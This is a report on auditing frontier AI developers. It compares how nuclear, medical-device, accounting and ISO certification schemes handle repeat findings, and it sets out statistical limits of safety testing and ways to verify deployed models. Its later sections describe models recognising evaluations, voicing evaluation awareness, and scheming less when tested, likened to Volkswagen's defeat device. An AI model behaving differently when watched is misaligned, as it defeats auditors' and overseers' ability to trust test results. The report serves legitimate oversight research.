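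Mandatory rotation, the usual remedy for auditors growing too close to their clients, does little on its own. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a plant when 29% of readings were false. A plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the American securities regulator supported mandatory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. California does require companies to change their greenhouse gas emissions verifiers every six years.

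For AI audits, rotating individual auditors gradually would be better than replacing the whole firm at once. If a third of the team changed each year, new people would join while others still knew the systems. Gradual rotation would also save time, since audit managers told Short and colleagues that returning staff can work faster because they know the site. It would also make an old failing less likely to disappear from the record, as one did when X changed auditors.

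### Making auditors liable

Another proposal is to let people sue an auditor whose careless work contributed to harm. This could make auditors more careful, particularly large firms with money to lose, but only if somebody discovers the mistake. The threat of losing their licences had little effect on the Gujarat auditors because the regulator seldom examined their reports closely.

Lawsuits are also slow and uncertain. TÜV Rheinland spent years in court over PIP, and courts disagreed about its responsibility. A small non-profit auditor might be unable to compensate victims of a serious AI accident, and the possibility of such a claim could drive it out of the market, leaving developers with even fewer auditors.

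Brundage and colleagues instead propose "safe harbours", legal protections for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices. They want these protections to leave no gap in liability. One sensible rule would hold auditors liable for knowingly false statements, or for claiming to have run tests they didn't, but not for missing a danger that a competent auditor could also have missed. Courts would struggle to apply this rule until auditors agree on what competent work involves.

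### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can also put pressure on audit firms by publishing criticisms of their quality control that they fail to address within a year. The government would give final approval to the AI body's standards, but the body could work at the pace of the private sector. A separate accreditation programme would have several tiers, with endorsements for specialties.

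Such a body would fill a gap in the old Gujarat system, where auditors had rules but almost nobody checked their readings. The Gujarat result supports repeating part of the auditors' work, though it is not direct evidence for a new oversight body. Repeating the work is more demanding than reading the auditors' files, but a reviewer who only read the file on Ali Enterprises might have seen a completed checklist and no mention of a locked door.

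Suppose an AI auditor's report contains 50 claims that another team could check, such as "this monitor raises an alarm when the agent calls an unapproved server". After receiving the report, the oversight body could pick ten claims at random and send its own team to repeat those tests. If five of the 50 claims were false, the team would have about a 69% chance of catching at least one. The auditor would not know which ten would be tested, so it would have to take care over all 50. Random rechecks are the part of the Gujarat reform that transfers most easily, because they depend on the number of claims rather than the number of companies.

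The checkers would have to come from outside the audit market. In Gujarat they came from colleges whose own auditing licence covered a different class of plant, so they had no stake in the market they were checking. Government institutes that already test AI models could do this for frontier developers, but they would have to stay out of the paid audits themselves. Duflo and colleagues also warn that checkers and auditors might begin to collude over a period longer than their two-year study.

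A threat to revoke an auditor's accreditation would be less credible if only three auditors could do the work, because removing one would overload the other two. Smaller sanctions would be easier to use, such as making an auditor repeat a poor audit at its own expense, barring the individuals responsible, or publishing the auditor's error rate.

Training more auditors would make revocation more credible, but it could also make leniency more common. Short and colleagues cite research in which auditors were laxer when they faced more competition or hoped to sell the client other services. If developers still chose their own auditors, a larger market would give them more chances to find a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this, along with cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These rules should be in place before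 the number of auditors grows, since audit firms that attract clients by being lenient will have a strong reason to oppose them.

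## What do established schemes do when the same failing is found again?

Better auditors produce more reliable findings, but someone still has to decide what to do when the same failing is found again. Four established schemes have detailed rules that bear on this: those for certified management systems, medical devices, American nuclear power plants and accounting firms. In an ordinary case, none of the four automatically responds more severely to a third failure than to a second.

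The schemes also differ in what they count as a repeat. The simplest definition is a non-conformity against a requirement that the company had already failed to meet in an earlier audit. By that definition, an AI developer has a repeat finding if one of its agents lacks a monitor because nobody told the monitoring team about it, and another lacks one a year later because the software crashed, even though the causes are different. An auditor who compared only the requirements could also miss a cause that recurs. For example, poor communication between teams could leave an agent unmonitored one year and a former employee's password active the next.

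### Management systems: the certifier decides

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, also governs the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that AI developers hold. The 2015 edition was still in use in April 2026, when India's accreditation body, NABCB, combined the standard's clauses with the additions from ISO/IEC 42006 in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026).

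The certifier can accept a client's plan to fix a minor non-conformity, but for a major one it must verify that the client has carried out the correction and the corrective action before it grants or renews the certificate. These checks have time limits. For example, if PJR, an American certifier, cannot verify the fix for a major non-conformity within six months of a second-stage audit, the client must repeat that audit.

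At the yearly surveillance visit, the auditor reviews what the client did about earlier findings. If the same gap has reappeared, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the corrective action failed and grade the new finding as major. But the standard does not require this, and it does not define a repeat finding or set an automatic consequence for one.

The closest it comes is in the grounds for suspension, which include a management system that has "persistently or seriously" failed to meet requirements. DNV, a large Norwegian certifier, uses "persistently and seriously" in its *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*. Read literally, DNV's wording would not cover a client whose failings are persistent but never serious, although DNV's examples include an inadequate response to known non-conformities.

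In many schemes, a DNV suspension normally lasts no more than six months. DNV then checks whether the client has resolved the problem, and either restores the certificate or, in most cases, withdraws it permanently. BSI can also reduce the scope of the certificate. This is fair to a factory with one bad production line and several good ones, but it could be misleading for an AI developer. A company that repeatedly failed to monitor its internal agents might keep a certificate that no longer covered those agents, and few customers would notice the change.

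A client cannot easily hide its audit record by changing certifiers. When a client transfers its certificate, the new certifier must obtain evidence such as earlier audit reports and documents on corrective actions, according to slides on the standard by IAS (2021), an American accreditation body.

### Medical devices: a repeat adds one point

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use a single audit of a manufacturer. The auditor grades each non-conformity from 1 to 5, using a method from *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012) by GHTF, a voluntary group of regulators and industry representatives. *Workshop* (Winter, 2018), a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration, explains that one aim of the method was to offer finer grades than the usual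 minor and major.

MDSAP's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021) sets out how auditors add up the points:

- 3 points if the requirement directly affects the safety or performance of devices, or 1 point if its effect is indirect
- 1 more point if the non-conformity is a repeat
- 1 more if the company neither documented a required procedure nor carried it out
- 1 more if a device that does not meet requirements reached the market

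A total of 6 counts as 5.

In one of GHTF's examples, a company's quality manual requires it to set quality objectives, and auditors find none in two consecutive years. The effect on safety is indirect, so the grade is 1 + 1 = 2. In another, a supplier changes a specification without proper control, and a faulty product ships as a result. An earlier audit had found a failing under the same supplier requirement, so the grade is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

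MDSAP requires auditors to notify the regulators within five working days if an audit produces a single grade 5 or at least three grade 4s. Without the point for repetition, the supplier failing would have been a 4, which does not trigger a notice by itself.

However, repetition can add only one point. A company that has failed a requirement in three audits gets the same grade as one that has failed it in two. If the failing directly affects safety but no faulty device reaches the market and a procedure exists, the grade rises from 3 to 4 the second time and stays there.

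GHTF and MDSAP count a finding as a repeat if it falls under the same numbered sub-clause of the quality standard as an earlier finding. If auditors find a badly validated coating process one year and a badly validated moulding process later, the second finding is a repeat because both fall under the same sub-clause. Auditors therefore do not have to prove a common cause, which is often difficult. But the rule may count two unrelated faults as a repeat, and it misses a persistent weakness that auditors record under different sub-clauses.

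The two documents differ on how far back auditors should look for an earlier finding. GHTF's auditors check the last two audits that covered the sub-clause, while MDSAP's check all audits in the previous three years. If auditors examine a requirement only every second year, GHTF's rule covers four years and would catch repeats that MDSAP's would miss. GHTF chose a short period partly because older findings may no longer describe the company.

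Both documents count only findings by the same auditing organisation. A manufacturer that changes auditors could therefore have a known failing graded as new, much as old findings dropped out of view when X changed auditors under the Digital Services Act.

MDSAP auditors should not normally record a new repeat while the company is carrying out an accepted plan on schedule. An AI scheme should probably copy this exception, because some faults take longer than a year to fix properly, and a company that expects a penalty for an unfinished repair has a reason to choose a quick patch. If the auditor can show that the plan is not working, they can instead record a non-conformity for the company's corrective action system.

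### Nuclear plants: more findings bring more inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its own inspectors and bases at least two at each nuclear power station. It evaluates every reactor each quarter, using the inspectors' findings and nearly two dozen performance indicators that the owners submit, according to *Reactor Performance* (2024), the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear's record of past ratings.

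Each finding or indicator receives a colour for its safety significance, from Green (very low) through White (low) and Yellow (moderate) to Red (high). The colours determine which of five columns the plant is placed in on a table called the Action Matrix. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (May 2026), a chapter of the inspection manual, contains the current version.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
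|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspection |
| 2 | Other White results | Reviews the operator's analysis of the cause |
| 3 | One Yellow | Also checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Inspects the whole range of problems and assesses safety culture |
| 5 | The NRC is no longer reasonably sure that the operator can or will protect the public | Orders a shutdown |

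A plant in Column 4 gets a longer special inspection, known as IP 95003. The NRC also expects the operator to commission an outside assessment of its safety culture, and to explain its plans to the commissioners, normally within six months. After the inspection, the NRC sends a letter listing what the operator has committed to do. It can order a shutdown at this stage but does not have to.

The plant stays in Column 4 until inspectors have closed the original findings and confirmed that the operator has met the commitments in the letter. A few months of good performance are not enough, even if the plant has no open findings. For up to two years afterwards, the NRC can keep senior managers involved and carry out up to 200 hours of additional inspection.

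### Palo Verde's route through Column 4

The Palo Verde plant in Arizona went through this process under an earlier version of the rules. In 2004 it emerged that some pipes in the emergency cooling system had contained air instead of water for years, and the NRC issued a Yellow finding. In 2006 an emergency diesel generator at Unit 3 twice started without producing electricity, which led to a White finding.

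The NRC put Unit 3 in Column 4 in early 2007. That column is for "multiple/repetitive" degradation, and the NRC's manual at the time defined repetitive degradation as five or more consecutive quarters with two White results or one Yellow in the same area of safety. The pipes and the generator were very different equipment, but both belonged to the systems that limit damage in an accident. The NRC was therefore tracking persistent weakness in an area of safety, whereas MDSAP would have looked for a second failure under the same sub-clause.

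A large inspection followed in the autumn of 2007, and a letter the following February set out the operator's commitments. The NRC returned Unit 3 to routine oversight in March 2009, about two years after it had entered Column 4. In an explanation of Column 4 posted for Palo Verde, the NRC said it was prudent to make sure performance had actually improved before letting a plant leave. The operator kept its licence throughout, so the main effect of the repeat finding was two years of close inspection and compulsory improvement.

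### The NRC stops adding up White findings

Until this year, several White findings could together move a plant up the matrix. Under the October 2024 edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, three simultaneous White results in one area of safety put a plant in Column 3. If the area stayed in that state for more than five quarters and there was a fourth White result, the plant moved to Column 4.

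In NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), the staff proposed ending the rule that added White results together. They argued that White findings have limited significance and that no plant had reached Column 3 this way since 2015. They also proposed not counting White findings that operators identify themselves, to encourage them to look for problems, although inspectors would still check the repairs. The commissioners approved both changes in January, in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The May manual no longer defines repetitive degradation, but Column 4 has kept its name.

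The staff's evidence does not settle whether the rule was unnecessary. No plant reached Column 3 through White findings in ten years, but that could be because operators fixed their second White finding quickly for fear of a third. The change also removes the automatic response to a plant that collects a White finding every year, which can now stay in Column 2 indefinitely. Inspectors can still cite an operator for inadequate corrective action, and a pattern of failing to prevent significant problems from recurring can be grounds for Column 5, but both depend on the NRC's judgment.

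A regulator can apply even a well-designed matrix only to problems that somebody has found. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. A month later, the NRC told a public meeting near the plant that Davis-Besse was among the best performers in the country, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011).

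The staff's own figures are consistent with this. Of 84 findings above Green between 2015 and 2024, 65% either became evident without anyone looking for them or came from follow-up of events and similar checks. The rest came from the NRC's inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. In February the staff proposed changes to the routine inspections as well, in NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). If inspectors found fewer problems as a result, plants would appear in better columns without being any safer.

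### Accounting firms: fix it or see it published

When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) first issues an inspection report on an audit firm, it withholds any criticisms of the firm's system of quality control. Those that the firm addresses to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months stay private. The Board publishes the rest, subject to possible review by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator.

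According to PCAOB's *Staff Guidance Concerning the Remediation Process*, the Board asks whether the firm has made "substantial, good faith progress" towards the relevant objectives within the year, so the firm does not have to solve the problem completely in that time. This standard is realistic, because a large firm can rewrite its training in a year but may need longer to change how thousands of auditors work. However, a criticism can therefore remain private while the failing continues.

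The PCAOB's May 2008 report on Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, included private criticisms, among them that its auditors too often relied on the views of the managers they were supposed to check. The Board decided that Deloitte had not done enough to address the criticisms within a year, and published them in October 2011. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* stresses that publication is a judgment on a firm's efforts in the 12 months after the report, not a broad judgment on the firm. By the time investors could read the criticisms, the report was more than three years old and much could have changed at Deloitte.

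Yearly inspections make it harder to tell what counts as a repeat. A firm's next inspection can begin before the Board has ruled on its response to the previous one. StoneTurn's *Responding to PCAOB State of Flux* (2021) points out that a new report may therefore repeat criticism of a failing that the firm has since fixed. StoneTurn advises companies on such matters, so it has some reason to take the firms' side, but any scheme with yearly audits and a year to fix failings has this problem. The auditor needs to record when the fix took effect and separate evidence from before and after that date.

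Besides publication, the PCAOB can impose sanctions through enforcement actions. It completed 37 of these in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Of the 33 that concerned the performance of an audit, 73% included alleged violations of quality control standards.

### One failing in three yearly audits

Suppose an AI developer promises to monitor every internal agent with software. In the first yearly audit, the auditor finds that 40 of the developer's 400 agents are unmonitored, and the developer connects them to the monitoring software. The auditor finds 25 new unmonitored agents in the second audit, which the developer also connects, and another 30 in the third. Each time, agents go unmonitored because engineers can start them without telling the monitoring team. No unmonitored agent is known to have done any harm.

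The developer has fixed every instance of the failing that an auditor found but has never removed its cause. The four schemes' responses would depend partly on how they define the failing.

Under **ISO/IEC 17021-1**, the certifier would probably record a minor non-conformity the first time and accept the developer's plan. In the second year it could grade the gap as major, since the corrective action had failed. The developer would then have to convince the certifier that it had fixed the cause. If the certifier accepted the 25 new connections as sufficient, the developer would keep its certificate. The third audit might be the full reassessment, and the certifier could then refuse to renew the certificate until the developer stopped engineers from starting unmonitored agents. It could also have suspended the certificate earlier. The standard does not guarantee a strict response, however,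 because the certifier could instead accept a third repair.

Under MDSAP, an auditor who treats monitoring as directly relevant to safety would grade the failing 3 in the first year and 4 in the second and third. None of these grades would trigger a notice to regulators by itself. If an unmonitored agent damaged another company's systems, that might count as the equivalent of releasing a faulty device, which would raise a repeat to 5 and trigger a notice. An auditor who instead regarded monitoring as an internal rule with no direct effect on safety would give grades of only 1, 2 and 2. The auditor's view of how monitoring relates to safety therefore affects the grade more than repetition does.

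If inspectors rated each gap White, the developer would be in Column 2 of the Action Matrix every year. Under the rules that applied until this year, three open White findings in one area would have put it in Column 3, but the first two would still have been open only if inspectors had refused to close them. One Yellow finding would put the developer in Column 3, and a second while the first was still open would put it in Column 4. An inspector who insisted on a sound analysis of the cause might stop the pattern in the first year, because connecting 40 agents would not be enough to close the finding. White gaps that the developer found itself would not count towards its column, though inspectors would still check the repair.

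Under the PCAOB's rule, the first criticism would stay private for a year. The Board would then decide whether connecting 40 agents was substantial progress towards monitoring all of them. It might well decide that it was, since the number of unmonitored agents had fallen from 40 to 25. In that case, the public would never learn of the first finding. Otherwise, the Board would publish the criticism. The third audit would start another private year for what is really the same problem.

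In this case, none of the four schemes automatically requires a stronger response to the third finding than to the second. The people in charge could respond more firmly, and good ones probably would. But a developer that fixed only the instances found, and not their underlying cause, could reasonably hope to continue that way for years.

### Graded steps or the threat of withdrawal?

MDSAP and the NRC both respond to repeated failings in fixed steps, though in different ways. ISO/IEC certification has intermediate measures, but the certifier chooses when to use them, so the scheme relies mainly on the threat of withdrawing the certificate.

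The main argument for graded steps is that a small sanction is easier to use. The NRC can send more inspectors to a plant without arguing that the plant should shut down. The operator also knows in advance roughly what will happen after another serious finding. Outsiders can see from a plant's column that its performance is declining, long before anyone considers taking away its licence.

The Gujarat experiment supports this argument, because nearly all the pollution cuts came from the plants that had the most to fear from the regulator. Similarly, if only a disaster could put an AI developer's certificate at risk, the developer would probably try to avoid disasters but could tolerate a moderate failing for years.

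Steps have drawbacks too. A company may find one step bearable and stay there, as a nuclear operator could now do in Column 2. Companies also have a reason to dispute any classification that would move them up a step, such as Yellow instead of White. The NRC bases its colours largely on estimates of how much a fault adds to the risk of an accident. Nobody can yet make comparable estimates for running an AI agent without a monitor, so an AI scheme with five precise grades could look more scientific than it is.

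Relying on withdrawal avoids much of this false precision. The certifier only has to decide whether the company still deserves its certificate, and can consider everything, including a pattern that no points system anticipated. Withdrawal also gets senior managers' attention, because losing a certificate may mean losing customers. Leaving the decision to an experienced person has some merit in a new field where nobody knows which failings matter most.

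A certifier's threat to withdraw a certificate is hard to make believable. Withdrawal loses the certifier a client and may disrupt many businesses that require their suppliers to be certified, so accepting one more repair is always easier. Customers of frontier AI developers also have few alternatives to switch to, so publishing a finding would probably be a more practical sanction than withdrawal.

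For AI developers, it would make most sense to increase scrutiny automatically after a repeat finding but decide penalties case by case. A second finding against the same requirement could lead to a deeper, company-wide audit of the cause, at the developer's own expense. A third could be published promptly and lead to a formal decision, with reasons, on whether to suspend the certificate. Neither step would require anyone to calculate how dangerous an unmonitored agent is.

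The scheme should also give developers credit for failings they discover themselves, as the NRC now does for White findings, because outsiders will miss many of them. It should not give credit for a second failing with the same cause. Otherwise a developer could receive credit every year for reporting the same gap without ever fixing it.

### The four rule sets compared

| Scheme | What counts as the same failing | Who decides | What escalates | What resets the record |
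|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | No definition; the auditor judges whether the earlier corrective action worked | The certifier | Minor to major, then suspension, then withdrawal or a narrower scope; none of it automatic | The certifier accepts the corrective action |
| MDSAP | A finding against the same sub-clause within three years, even if the fault is different | The auditor sets the grade; each regulator decides how to respond | The grade, by one point however often the failing recurs, up to a maximum of 5 | Three years without a finding against that sub-clause |
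| NRC Action Matrix | No definition since May 2026; two Yellow findings open at once count together, whatever their causes | The NRC | The depth of inspection and the seniority of the officials involved, up to a shutdown | Inspectors accept the repair; leaving Column 4 also requires the operator to meet its written commitments |
| PCAOB | A particular criticism that the firm has not adequately addressed after 12 months | The Board, with possible review by the SEC | Private criticism becomes public | The Board accepts that the firm has made enough progress |

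## What changes when the audited object is a model rather than a factory?

Rules about repeat findings depend on an auditor being able to come back a year later and examine the same thing. In a factory this is usually possible, because the gauge, the procedure and the fire exit are still there. But an AI developer may retrain or replace a model several times a year, or give it new tools. Nobody can find a fault by looking at a model's weights the way an engineer might find a crack in a pump, so auditors have to judge a model mostly by testing it. This raises problems that factory auditors seldom face.

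### What clean tests can prove

An inspector at a pump factory tests a sample of pumps because any one of them might have a bad casting. Copies of a model are identical, so the auditor needs to test only one, but any fault in it is in all the others too. The inputs do vary, because users can type anything and an agent will process web pages and files nobody foresaw. The auditor therefore has to sample situations, and no complete list of them exists.

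Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and an auditor runs *n* independent tests drawn at random from those uses. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants to know the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result. By the usual convention, a rate is too high if it would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the limit is where

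(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", an auditor who runs *n* independent tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The real number could be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need 30 million tests with no failures. More testing also adds risk, because an agent with live tools can do harm during a test.

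The expected number of failures depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by expected use in the same way, but with three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the second adds failures to refuse, and the third also adds gibberish. Under any definition, some harms are so rare that testing cannot settle how often they occur. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a rate below which no affordable number of clean tests is informative.

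### Why the real bound is usually worse

The rule of three requires independent tests, but AI tests are rarely independent. An auditor might write 100 scenarios and reword each one 30 times to get 3,000 tests. A model that handles one wording well will probably handle most of the others, so in the worst case the auditor has only 100 independent tests and a bound of 3%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) deals with this by treating each underlying question, rather than each rewording, as the statistical unit.

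Published zeros can be hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined examples from several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. An auditor could not simply use any of these counts as *n*. A reported 0% with no denominator is even harder to interpret, because it may be a small percentage rounded down.

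The tests also have to represent real use. Researchers tend to write clear, self-contained prompts, while customers paste in half-finished documents and change their minds. Attackers look for a request that works and then repeat it, so a model's average performance on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how well it resists attacks.

The best available approach is to use a random sample of real requests to bound the rate of ordinary failures, and to have specialists attack the model in a separate test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to predict failures too rare to appear in the sample. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. This let them forecast failures at up to about 1,000 times as many queries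 as they had tested.

Auditors also need to know when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a running upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure. Testing stops once the bound is low enough. The bound must be calculated from the results as they arrive, because any bound fixed in advance would have to be 100% without assumptions about the inputs. The method assumes that future inputs resemble the tested ones, so it cannot replace monitoring after release.

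### Is the served model the audited one?

A factory auditor can read the serial number on a pump, but a customer who sends a question to an AI service sees only the model's name and the text of the reply.

An auditor with access to the weights can record a hash of the tested model, which is a short code computed from the model's file that changes if even one weight changes. The developer can later compute the hash of the model in service and compare the two.

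Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's second calculation, but remote attestation reduces the need for this trust. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read. The processor signs a report containing a hash of what is loaded there. The report also includes a fresh number from whoever is checking, so nobody can reuse an old report.

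*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a scheme in which hardware ties a model's hash to its audit result and later stops if someone loads a model with a different hash. Providers often round a model's weights to save memory, which changes the hash, so the hardware can also certify that the rounded model came from the original.

An auditor needs a record of the model's configuration as well as a hash of its weights, because the weights alone do not determine its behaviour. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which the weights stay the same but the developer loosens a filter, adds a tool or sends some users' requests to another model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) covers part of the configuration by tying each answer to the model, the input and the system prompt (which contains the operator's standing instructions).

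Without the provider's cooperation, an auditor can only compare outputs statistically, which works better for big differences than for small ones. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish a full model's text from text by the same model with rounded weights, and the classifiers did no better than guessing.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a test from TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to detect services that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for ordinary differences in settings, and counts the answers that are still surprising. In 13 of 16 test cases, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting, from 200 requests, a service that swapped 10% of its answers. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release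 of the same model, it detected nothing. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most frontier models.

An auditor who gets a positive result should ask questions before making a finding. The highest false-alarm rate for *API-TAIL* among 26 apparently honest services was 6.9%. Even at a rate of 5%, an auditor who ran such a test monthly would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

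Deliberate substitution is probably a bigger worry with resellers than with frontier developers that serve their own models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared 17 unofficial services with the official ones they claimed to offer, and found significant differences in performance. At a frontier developer, an auditor is more likely to encounter an ordinary update that the developer didn't mention.

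### Which changes reopen an audit?

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) illustrates how quickly an audit can go out of date. In September 2025, Facchini had four language models act as venture investors and decide whether to fund a start-up, and with how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. A year later, providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth still had its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was about four-fifths as large as before.

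The providers' documents promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider did not give the promised notice. A one-year certificate could therefore still be valid after the provider had changed the model it described, and its holder might not find out.

The EU's rule on substantial modifications and a US Food and Drug Administration scheme for medical devices both let makers specify future changes in advance. Such rules work only if an update changes what the developer said it would and little else.

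*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) tested that assumption. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of input an update should affect, such as medical questions, and publishes a hash of the declaration so that nobody can change it later. The old and new models then answer the same requests. Any decision that changes outside the declared area counts as leakage, which can be measured without knowing the right answers.

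Updates meant for one area also changed the model's decisions in others. With a common low-cost training method, only about 7–36% of the decisions that changed were inside the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9% of the model's decisions on other subjects, but accuracy on those subjects rose by only 1.1 percentage points because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. An auditor who looked only at the average score would have missed these changes.

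Usama and Qadir reduced leakage by also training the new model to match the old one's decisions on unrelated prompts. A few hundred to a few thousand samples were then enough to certify leakage below 5%. But this worked only for decisions such as multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, processing an unchanged model's requests in different batches altered the substance of 11–21% of its answers, and they could not certify any update.

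Brundage and colleagues would let a conclusion lapse when one of its stated conditions changes, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly proposes reopening only the conclusions that an update affects. For a frontier developer, that might look like this:

| Change | What to check again | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | Every claim about how the model behaves | Findings about approvals, staffing and access |
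| New system prompt or looser filter | Tests that used the old settings | Tests of the model without them |
| New tool, such as e-mail | What the agent can reach, and whether the monitor covers it | Tests of products without the tool |
| New group of users | Failure rates based on the old users' requests | Evidence that the model is capable of something dangerous |
| Alarms sent to a different team | How quickly staff respond | Tests of the model |

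Charnock and colleagues suggest that their lightest level of access might be enough for a minor update, with deeper access for a large jump in capability. That is sensible, but Usama and Qadir's results are a reason not to classify an update as minor just because the developer meant it to be. The auditor could first run the old and new models on the same broad set of requests, then use the results to decide how deep the new audit should be.

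### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave differently during an audit if something in a prompt resembles the tests it encountered in training, whereas a pump works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness".

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest. The table combines this result with earlier figures, some cited by Li and colleagues and others collected by Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) in *The Evaluation Differential*.

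| Year | Model | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Runs of a scheming test in which the model's reasoning mentioned evaluation | Up to a third |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | How often the model voiced awareness, from early to late in training | 20%, rising to 80% |
| 2025 | Nine frontier models | Telling tests from real use when asked | Up to 0.83 |
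| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Transcripts in one alignment test in which the model voiced awareness | About 9% |
| 2026 | Claude | Internal signs of recognition, whether or not voiced | 26% of problems in a coding test, 16% in a test of destructive coding, under 1% of real conversations |
| 2026 | 12 models | Telling tests from real use when asked | 0.76 to 0.89 |

The rows measure different things, so the fall from 80% to 9% does not show that awareness declined. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

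A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested led to less. But Kaplan cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

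The auditor's identity could also be a clue that the model is being audited. Krywko reports that Transluce kept the task the same but varied who the user appeared to be, and that models gave slightly more cautious answers to users who seemed to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not.

The obvious comparison is Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which software known as a defeat device detected the official emissions test and fully applied the cars' pollution controls only then. The cars passed in the laboratory, but researchers eventually found that they emitted far more on the road.

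Volkswagen deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how its cars ran during them. A model may learn to distinguish tests from real use as a side effect of training, without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it. So if an auditor finds that a model behaves differently in the two settings, the developer may not have cheated. It may have relied on its tests without checking whether the results carried over to real use, which it can correct.

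### What a recognised test is still worth

Some conclusions hold even if the model knew it was being tested. If it helped to plan a cyberattack during a test, it is capable of doing so. A claim that it rarely misbehaves is much less reliable. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, below a limit of 10%. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. Running more of the same tests would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

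For a model, the closest equivalent to measuring a car's emissions on the road is to examine ordinary use. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points are right, so auditors need samples of real use to find common failings and designed tests to learn about disasters that have not occurred. Real conversations also contain customers' private data, which the auditor may not be allowed to read, so the developer may have to run the auditor's checks on those conversations and hand over only the results.

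Auditors can also give the model the same task in test-like and realistic settings and report the difference. If they have access to the model's internals, they can adjust its internal activity during a test. Kaplan describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used this kind of adjustment to make it behave as it did with real users.

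Sometimes an auditor cannot honestly give a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs identified the situation as a test too often for the results to be reliable. An auditor in this situation should record the claim as unverified and leave any earlier finding open.

### When a repair only fits the test

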